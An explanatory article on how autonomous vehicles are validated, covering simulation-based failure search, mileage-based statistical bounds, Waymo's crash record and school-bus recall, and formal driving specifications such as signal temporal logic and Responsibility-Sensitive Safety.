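# Validating autonomous vehicles: specifications, failure search, failure distributions and safety cases

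## What does it mean to validate an autonomous vehicle?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus whose software does some or all of the driving. Validating one means finding out whether it drives safely enough in the conditions it will meet. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as investigating whether a system satisfies a safety property in the domain where it operates. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software and machinery interact over time, such as a robot, an aircraft or a car.) Engineers do most of this work in simulation, partly because road-testing an unfinished vehicle can be dangerous and partly because a mature vehicle fails so rarely that they could wait a very long time to see a failure.

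The driving software usually has four parts. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into an estimate of where things are. Prediction forecasts what other road users will do next. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. Those commands move the vehicle, which changes what the sensors pick up, and the cycle repeats. *Principles of Safe Autonomy* (Mitra, 2026), a lecture course at the University of Illinois, presents much the same loop but without a separate block for prediction.

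Because of the loop, engineers cannot judge a vehicle's safety by examining the vehicle alone. As Corso and colleagues point out, a requirement such as "do not hit pedestrians" concerns the pedestrians as much as the car, so a test has to run both together, and over time. A perception error of several metres may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous if it persists for three seconds behind a slower car.

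### A truck and a car that cuts in

Suppose an automated truck is travelling on a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when a car travelling at 19 metres per second cuts in 20 metres ahead. The truck follows a crude rule. It measures the gap once a second, and if the reading is 25 metres or less, it starts to brake, slowing by 2 metres per second every second until the two speeds match. But the sensors don't measure the car's position exactly, so each reading is the true gap plus some error.

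The numbers in the truck example are invented. Its model is similar to the automatic-braking example in Mitra's lectures, which tracks two positions and one speed. Mitra notes that the braking example omits, among other things, sensing uncertainty, the lead driver's behaviour, friction, and any vehicle behind. The truck example includes sensing uncertainty but omits the other three.

In this example, the *system under test* is the truck with its braking rule. A *disturbance* is anything outside the system's control that can push it towards failure, which here means the sensor error in each second. A fuller model would also include disturbances from the car's driver, such as braking hard after the cut-in. The boundary between the system and its disturbances is partly a choice. If engineers include the perception software in the system under test, the disturbances are the rain or glare that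 causes its errors, rather than the errors themselves.

A *trajectory*, written τ, is the full second-by-second record of one run: the gaps, readings, brake commands and errors. The *nominal distribution* p gives the probability of each trajectory in normal operation. Engineers build it from expert knowledge or fit it to data. For the truck, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 metres, and each second's error is independent of the last. The *specification* ψ is a precise statement of required behaviour that every trajectory either meets or violates. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about time. For the truck, the specification is that the gap stays above zero. A *failure* is a trajectory that violates the specification, written τ ∉ ψ.

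With perfect readings the truck brakes at once and never comes closer than 14 metres. To hit the car it must miss three readings in a row:

| Second | True gap | Truck misses the car if the error exceeds | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 5 m | 0.16 |
| 2 | 14 m | 11 m | 0.014 |
| 3 | 8 m | 17 m | 0.00034 |

If the truck starts braking at any of these three readings, the gap stops shrinking with at least 2 metres left. If it misses all three, the gap falls to 2 metres with the truck still closing at 6 metres per second, and braking no longer helps.

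### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three things that an engineer might want from a simulator. They write them in terms of the disturbances, since with the system and its environment held fixed the disturbances determine everything else in the run. In terms of trajectories they come to this:

- *Falsification*: find any τ such that τ ∉ ψ.
- *Most likely failure analysis*: find the τ that maximises p(τ), subject to τ ∉ ψ.
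- *Failure probability estimation*: compute P_fail = E[1{τ ∉ ψ}], where τ is drawn from p and 1{·} equals one for a failure and zero otherwise.

In the truck example, three errors of 20 metres each are enough for a falsification. The readings are then 40, 34 and 28 metres, and the truck never brakes in time, so the engineer learns that a collision is possible. This failure is a poor guide to what to fix, because three errors that large in a row are very unlikely. The most likely failure has errors only just above 5, 11 and 17 metres, and its probability density under the assumed bell curve is over four million times as high. The failure probability is the product of the last column, about 7 in 10 million, or one collision in every 1.3 million such cut-ins.

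The tasks differ in how accurately the nominal distribution p must be known. Falsification does not need p at all. Finding the most likely failure requires p only to rank failures by likelihood, so an error that scales every likelihood by the same constant is harmless. Any error in p carries over into an estimate of the failure probability, which Corso and colleagues consider important for acceptance and certification.

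We can solve the truck problem by multiplication because it has only three errors and one rule. A realistic scene has many road users and runs for many more time steps. The Stanford AI Lab notes in a post on the same survey that the space of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with their length. Nobody can write out the full table for such a scene. Even in the toy problem, an engineer who drew errors at random would need more than a million runs, on average, to see one collision. Much of the research looks for ways around these limits.

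### Proof and test

Engineers often mention verification and validation together, but they mean different things. In the definition that Corso and colleagues adopt, verification is proving that a system meets its requirements. Validation is making sure that the system fulfils its intended purpose in the environment where it will operate.

In the truck example, verification means proving from the braking rule that the truck will not hit the car if no error ever exceeds 17 metres. The truck must brake by the third reading at the latest, and from there it stops in time. This proof covers every possible sequence of errors within the bound, without any simulation. But no proof about the braking rule can answer the validation questions of whether errors really do stay below 17 metres on a wet road at dusk, and whether the requirement was sensible in the first place. A truck that closes to within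 2 metres of the car's bumper, for example, still satisfies "gap above zero".

The proof was possible only because the rule was known. Methods that use knowledge of a system's internals are *white-box* methods. A *black-box* method needs no such knowledge; it feeds disturbances into a simulation and records what happens. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and they place "gray-box" systems in between. A modern driving stack is usually a black box by this definition, even to its own developers. Researchers have formally verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but those techniques do not scale to networks with millions or billions of weights. Black-box methods also have a commercial advantage, because an outside assessor or regulator can apply them without the manufacturer revealing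 how the software works.

A search that finds no collisions does not guarantee that there are none, even for very simple systems. Mitra's example is the Collatz problem, which starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Every starting number tried, up to about 2⁷⁰, eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do. The Stanford AI Lab post lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that an autonomous vehicle system is safe after a search finds no failures.

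### The Stanford course and textbook

The survey is partly the work of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), whose director, Mykel Kochenderfer, came to the subject from aviation. According to *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Stanford HAI's interview with him, his early work on airspace modelling and collision avoidance at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to pilots. Aviation was a good place to develop these methods because the failure is easy to state. Kochenderfer calls it "metal hitting metal", and he defines safety for automated driving in similarly physical terms. The lab's early driving studies used small scenes. Corso's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), tested a rules-based driving policy at a crosswalk with one pedestrian and at a T-intersection with several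 vehicles.

SISL now teaches the subject as a course, AA228V/CS238V, which Kochenderfer calls the first of its kind at Stanford. According to Stanford University's catalogue entry, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, students first fit and check a model and specify the property to be tested. They then study sampling-based methods for falsification and for estimating failure probability, and finish with formal methods such as *reachability analysis*, which computes all the states a system can enter from given starting states under given disturbances. The examples include air traffic control and self-driving cars.

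The programming assignments follow the same order. In Stanford University's *Project 1*, students look for the most likely failure of three systems. In *Project 2* they estimate failure probabilities, and in *Project 3* they estimate the volume of a reachable set. The titles of the first two include the word "efficiently" because, with unlimited computing time, random simulation would eventually solve both problems. For the last assignment, the *Final Project* of winter 2026, students choose their own system, apply a validation method to it and measure how well the method performs. The instructors strongly recommend a system that already has a simulator or is easy to model, so that students don't spend 90% of their time building the model and only 10% on validation. This advice is sensible for a ten-week course, but a company validating a real truck has to build the model.

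The accompanying textbook is *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026). Kochenderfer had announced the preprint by May 2025, and JuliaCon (2025), a conference for users of the Julia programming language, described the book as free to read as a PDF. Booksellers list the MIT Press edition for 10 November 2026. It follows two textbooks from the same circle of authors, Kochenderfer and Wheeler's *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019) and a 2022 volume on decision making. According to the publisher's description, from Penguin Random House, the book covers sampling-based failure analysis first and then formal methods for reachability, explainability and run-time monitoring. So "validation" in the title includes proof as well as testing, whereas the 2020 survey excluded formal verification.

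SISL is one of several groups in this field. Mitra's course at Illinois opens with three lectures on safety and verification, but most of it covers perception, control and planning. Ding Zhao runs the Safe AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon. Arief (2024) reports in *Developing Safe Cyber-Physical Systems for Safety-Critical Applications* that he wrote a dissertation on certifiable evaluation there before moving to SISL. Researchers at Michigan, Berkeley, Arizona State and TU Munich work on closely related problems.

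### What a simulation result can support

Kochenderfer said in the Stanford HAI interview that he wrote the book because he feared society would become "prematurely dependent on these systems before they're properly understood". He wants engineers to have tools that make a system safe, which he distinguishes from getting it through a certification process.

He is also cautious about what simulation can establish, saying, "You can only help build a safety case". A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. He says simulation can "only help" because one could always run more simulations, and there is no hard guarantee that the model did not miss something. The survey he co-wrote five years earlier was less guarded. It allowed that engineers may deem a system safe once they have explored the disturbances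 adequately without finding a failure, or once the estimated failure probability falls below an acceptable threshold.

The second reason is probably more serious, as the truck shows. In its most likely failure, the sensor reports the car at just over 25 metres for three seconds running, while the real gap shrinks from 20 metres to 8. Independent errors would produce this pattern only by a remarkable coincidence, but a tracking program that lags and keeps using an old estimate could produce it routinely. If the sensors instead make one error per cut-in and repeat it every second, the truck hits the car whenever that error exceeds 17 metres. This happens about 3.4 times in 10,000, or some 450 times as often as with independent errors, even though the truck, the braking rule and the spread of the errors are unchanged. Running more simulations with independent errors would have made the estimate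 more precise without correcting it.

Kochenderfer recommends making simulated scenarios match the real world as closely as possible, while remaining somewhat skeptical of them. After rigorous simulation, he would have a company start with a limited deployment, as the robotaxi operator Waymo did in places such as San Francisco, then use what it learns there to correct the models and expand gradually to other areas.

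## What can miles driven and crash rates show?

Road data is the only direct evidence of what happens in the real world, and even a limited deployment produces some. A truck on a motorway encounters real sensor errors, whether or not engineers modelled them correctly in simulation. But the worst crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before anyone can learn much about them.

### How many miles without a death?

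Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash. Its true rate of fatal crashes need not be zero, since the fleet may have been lucky. To see how high the rate could be, assume that fatal crashes happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

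e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. After 100 million miles without a fatal crash, for example, the bound is 3 per 100 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a magazine article on the report, gives the answer as 275 million miles without a death, or 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. No developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

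The required mileage has hardly changed since. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). At that rate, the requirement is 272 million miles. NHTSA's projection of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 would raise it to 303 million, though the first quarter usually has the lowest rate of the year. Driverless Future, a website on the industry, argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The site's own figures are 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, so counting crashes would raise the required mileage by only about 9%.

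All these figures assume no fatal crashes. A single fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and the required distance at the 2025 rate to about 430 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate within 20% of the true rate, at 95% confidence, requires data on about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate RAND used.

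Analysts therefore look for events that happen more often. Some count *disengagements*, when a safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. California has collected these counts from companies that test on its roads, but they are a weak measure. A cautious company that tells its drivers to intervene early will report more disengagements than a careless one, and so will a company that tests on difficult streets. After most interventions, it is also unclear whether a crash would have followed, and driverless robotaxis have no safety driver to take over. Injury crashes are a better measure because they are fairly common and clearly involve harm.

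### The robotaxi record

The strongest evidence concerns Waymo. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from state police records for passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo reweights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

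| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals use the same exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its own crash rates. They leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark, so they are somewhat too narrow, but the differences are clearly too large to be explained by chance.

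There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with incapacitating injuries. If none of the three crashes in this category was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate. If all three were fatal, the bound is 2.9. So 271 million miles are too few to show, from deaths alone, that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer fatal crashes likely, but this is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

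Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found much the same over shorter distances. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, and a 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest figures show 15 such injury crashes, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, with 88 compared with a predicted 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

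### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's staff wrote most of this research, which is a reason for caution. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a human driver to have reported them to the police. Of that 22%, 64 crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 60 to 76%.

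The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes count. But at the human rate Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to overlook about 140 to erase the difference. They also found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle, but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind. This smaller reduction probably explains why front-to-rear crashes have fallen least, since a car can do little about the driver behind it. However, IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that no other company volunteered its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any competitor.

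Raw crash counts are misleading because autonomous vehicle companies must report any physical contact, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. Waymo says that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both parties' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. To account for unreported human crashes, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, though it acknowledges that this estimate may not fit its cities. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The serious-injury and airbag figures do not use the correction.

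Which human drivers to compare against is harder to settle. Some critics cited by Infobae say that comparing a new car full of sensors with the average vehicle, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for the overall driving population. They were still 90% lower than for recent vehicles with modern driver assistance, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Neither benchmark isolates sober, attentive drivers. They seem the right comparison for judging whether the software drives well, while the average driver seems right for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries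 today.

The results also depend on the roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, and even within cities the results depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo reports similar injury-crash rates for its cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reductions are 90% and 65%. Against the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 73%. IIHS, which counted all police-reportable crashes over an earlier period, found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, it found a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers. It seems safe to say that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers in these cities taken together, but the exact percentage for any one city is much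 less certain.

### New cities and new software

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, says in the Infobae article that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. An average describes only the mix of streets, weather and software that produced it, and a company keeps changing all three.

Waymo says that its performance "remained robust" when it expanded to Atlanta, although the operating environment had changed substantially. By June 2026, injury crashes there were 87% below the human benchmark, and there had been no serious-injury crashes, a 100% reduction. The 100% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious-injury crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, and an equally safe fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

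Software changes are a bigger problem, because the rule of three assumes that λ stays constant and any new release can change it. One Waymo release reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo had replaced it by mid-November. The fleet was then driving two million miles a week, or about 18 million miles over that period. Even with no deaths, 18 million miles gives an upper bound of about 17 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 15 times the national death rate. Pooling miles across releases gives a tighter bound, but only if the releases are about equally safe.

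### The school buses

That September release had a fault in how it handled school buses. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing or whose stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

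The first known case was on 22 September. On the same day, in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. News coverage of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that there had been other such incidents. Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

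These failures caused no crashes, so they added nothing to any row of the table above. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars safely pass "thousands" of school buses every week, so 12 citations in seven weeks suggest a failure in well under 1% of encounters. But every affected car ran the same software, so the same circumstances could produce the same mistake in any of 3,067 cars, whereas one human driver misjudging a school bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so. Such a *systematic* fault violates the assumption that failures are independent.

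The violations continued after the software recall, according to an Austin school district spokesperson cited by Blad. The district had documented 19 by early December and 23 by late January. When it asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school pick-up and drop-off times, Waymo declined and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

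At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), citing federal investigators' preliminary findings, reports that the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Testing the driving software alone would miss this failure, because the remote assistant is also part of the system. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are a low standard for comparison here.

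On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total count is hidden and that the query is not a finding.

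The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The fleet drove perhaps 18 million miles on the faulty release and must have driven at least 100 million in the year that followed. If NHTSA's count runs up to the date of the query, and the incidents split evenly before and after the fix, the rate per mile fell by more than four-fifths. But a fully effective fix would have left only incidents with other causes, and outsiders can't tell how far short this one fell without the incident numbers.

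Waymo has had other systematic faults. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, and software that could let one enter a closed freeway construction zone at speed. NHTSA lists Waymo's interim measures as tighter weather limits for the first fault and restricted freeway driving for the second. Both narrowed the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so a good result against it would be weak evidence that the cars handle freeway construction zones safely.

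Road data exposed the school-bus fault. Waymo's engineers traced it in October, without having to wait for an injury, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing extended stop arms. They could do so because the rule is clear enough to check in every encounter. Once a car has stopped, it must stay stopped until the bus's lights go off and its stop arm goes in. Engineers can check the same rule before a release if someone has written it down precisely.

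## How is safe driving written as a specification that can be checked?

A specification such as the school-bus rule gives a yes-or-no answer, but most measures of safe driving are *metrics*, which are numbers on a scale. One metric is the smallest gap during a run. Another is *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed. When the car cuts in 20 metres ahead of the truck and the gap is closing at 6 metres per second, the time to collision is 3.3 seconds.

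An engineer can turn a metric into a specification by adding a threshold, such as "time to collision never falls below 2 seconds", but the specification then has the same weaknesses as the metric. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that the smallest distance takes no account of speed, so a 2-metre gap counts the same in a car park as on a motorway. Time to collision is infinite whenever two vehicles travel at the same speed, so a truck that follows one metre behind a car at 25 metres per second meets any threshold.

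### Signal temporal logic

Many driving rules concern order and timing, which a threshold on a single number can't express. *Signal temporal logic* (STL), a form of temporal logic, can express such rules. It starts from *predicates*, which are comparisons that are true or false at each moment, such as "gap > 2 m". Engineers combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and then add "always", "eventually" and "until", with time bounds where they need them. The school-bus rule becomes:

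always (stopped for a school bus → (speed < 0.1 m/s until (lights off and stop arm in)))

The arrow means "if … then". Even this short formula involves choices. The speed needs a tolerance, because a sensor may not read exactly zero when the car is at rest. The usual definition of "until" requires the second condition to come true eventually, so if a simulation ended while children were still boarding, a car that had waited correctly would violate the formula. Engineers can avoid this with a weaker "until", which is also satisfied if the first condition holds to the end of the run.

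A true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. *Robustness*, written ρ, is a number that gives the margin. It is positive when a trajectory meets the formula and negative when it violates it. Engineers calculate it from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| f > c | The quantity f exceeds c now | f − c |
| not φ | φ is false | −ρ(φ) |
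| φ and χ | Both are true | The smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(χ) |
| φ or χ | At least one is true | The larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(χ) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from a to b seconds ahead | The smallest ρ(φ) in that window |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment in the window | The largest ρ(φ) in that window |
| φ until[a,b] χ | χ becomes true in the window, and φ is true up to then | At each moment in the window, take the smaller of ρ(χ) and the lowest ρ(φ) so far; then keep the largest result |

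Suppose a simulator records gaps of 9, 5, 2.6 and 4 metres, one second apart, and the specification is that the gap always exceeds 2 metres. The margins are 7, 3, 0.6 and 2 metres. The robustness of an "always" specification is the smallest margin, here 0.6 metres, so the run would still satisfy the specification if every recorded gap were wrong by up to half a metre.

The same method works for nested formulas, such as "whenever the gap is below 3 metres, it must exceed 3.5 metres within one second". "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of the values for "not A" and B. At the third reading the gap is 2.6 metres, which is 0.4 below the 3-metre threshold, so "not A" gives −0.4. One second later the gap is 4 metres, which is 0.5 above the required 3.5, so B gives +0.5. The robustness at the third reading is therefore 0.5. The other three readings all give at least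 1, so the smallest value, 0.5 metres, is the robustness of the whole run.

### Why the minimum is a poor guide

Engineers can search for failures by looking for disturbances that push robustness below zero. But robustness is a minimum, so it depends only on the worst moment of the run. In the first example, the 5-metre gap could shrink to 2.7 metres and the robustness would still be 0.6. A search algorithm that tried this change could not detect from the robustness that the run had become more dangerous.

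A common remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

softmin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −(1/w) ln(e^(−wx₁) + … + e^(−wxₙ))

The parameter w controls how closely the result follows the true minimum. For margins of 7, 3, 0.6 and 2 metres and w = 1, the result is 0.31. A small change in the third margin now changes the result by about 75% as much, compared with 18% for the fourth, 7% for the second and almost nothing for the first. A search can therefore make progress by reducing any of the last three margins.

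The smooth value is always below the true minimum, by at most ln(n)/w. With four readings and w = 1, the error can reach 1.4 metres, so the smooth value may be negative for a run that meets the specification. Raising w to 10 cuts the largest error to 0.14 metres but brings back much of the original problem. It therefore makes sense to search with the smooth value and confirm each failure with the true minimum.

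Smoothing doesn't help when the system itself responds in steps. In the truck example, the truck brakes on time until the first sensor error crosses 5 metres, so the smallest gap stays at 14 metres whichever version of the minimum the engineer uses.

Robustness also depends on how the engineer scales the units, because a rule such as "gap above 2 metres and speed below 30 metres per second" compares metres with metres per second. And a 5-metre gap has the same robustness whether it is opening or closing. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, addressed this second problem by using a model of the vehicle's motion to predict what could happen next. They report that their measure was more precise than the traditional ones on recorded traffic. A trajectory planner that used it obeyed traffic rules more robustly than the human drivers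 in the recordings, though the comparison somewhat favours the planner because it was optimising that measure and the humans weren't.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

STL can express rules, but someone still has to decide which rules to write. "Always keep 2 metres away" is plainly too weak for a motorway. The best-known proposal comes from Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aimed for no more than one death per billion hours of driving. They estimated that demonstrating this by test-driving would take about 30 billion miles, so they proposed instead to define careful driving mathematically and check that the vehicle complies.

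They called the result *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). It is an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Under its five rules, a driver must not run into the car ahead, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on right of way when others fail to give it, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

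The first rule requires a safe following distance. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes T seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates during that time. Then it brakes too, but less hard. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = max(0, v_r T + ½aT² + (v_r + aT)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f))

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_r is the least braking it will then apply, and b_f is the most the front car will apply. For two cars at 20 metres per second, with T = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_r = 5 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared, this is

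10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

The first three terms are the rear car's total stopping distance, 54.35 metres, and the last is the front car's. Comparing stopping distances is enough because the front car brakes harder. If the two speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap keeps shrinking until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

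When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make a *proper response*. It has T seconds to react, then must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that always does this will never hit the car ahead, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_f or rolls backwards. Hasuo emphasises that the rule turns a question about the future into a condition that a computer can check from current speeds and positions. The actual gap minus d_min also serves as a signed safety score. At a gap of 25 metres the score is −4.35, so the rear car now has to respond, though a crash isn't necessarily coming.

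### Do the parameters decide the result?

The safe distance depends largely on the values assumed for the rear car's braking and response time. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the safe distance in the example rises from 29 to 40 metres. If it can still brake at 5 but takes a full second to respond, the distance is 44 metres.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined a much wider range of conditions. Intel funded the study, and one of its employees co-wrote it. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the safe gap ranged from 1.4 metres when the follower had far better brakes than the leader to 727 metres when the follower was on ice and the leader was on a good surface. With good braking on both sides, it was about 40 metres. They noted that other motorists would be unlikely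 to accept cars that kept a kilometre apart on a warm summer day in case of ice.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. It compares where the cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving. If the brakes in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 5, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the cars will collide unless they start at least 2.9 metres apart. The original proof isn't wrong, because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard, but software would be wrong to apply the formula when that assumption doesn't hold. They added a term to cover this case.

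Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged the trade-off. If b_f is very large, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow. If b_f is too small, a front car may brake harder than b_f, which the proof doesn't cover. They argued that regulators should set the values, with different ones for human drivers and automated vehicles, and for different road conditions. Another option is to fit the values to data. Hasuo quotes values from a 2020 calibration study by Xu, Wang and Wu, which used naturalistic driving records. These values give a safe distance of 34 metres at 20 metres per second.

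Koopman and colleagues suggested dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph. Engineers can then prove safety within each region using narrow limits on braking. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has correctly identified its region. This seems better than assuming a single worst case for all roads, but a car that fails to detect a patch of ice will use the braking limits for the wrong region. A report of "no RSS violations" means little unless the developer also publishes the parameters, since assuming gentler braking by the car in front makes violations rarer without making the vehicle safer.

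*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also objects that nobody can derive the consequences of RSS's rules, because RSS consists of equations of motion rather than logical statements. It offers a logic of obligations and permissions to fill the gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of the following-distance rule. Most of the remaining work is probably in covering all driving scenarios. Hasuo notes that each RSS rule applies to one type of scenario, that the number of scenarios is huge, and that a full proof needs a rule for every moment of driving.

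### From traffic law to logic

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, of the Technical University of Munich (TU Munich), object that the RSS rules have no legal basis. Their group starts from the law instead. This is difficult because traffic rules rarely contain the detail an engineer needs, as Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues found in an earlier project, *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. For motorways, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, combines the German road traffic regulation with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions.

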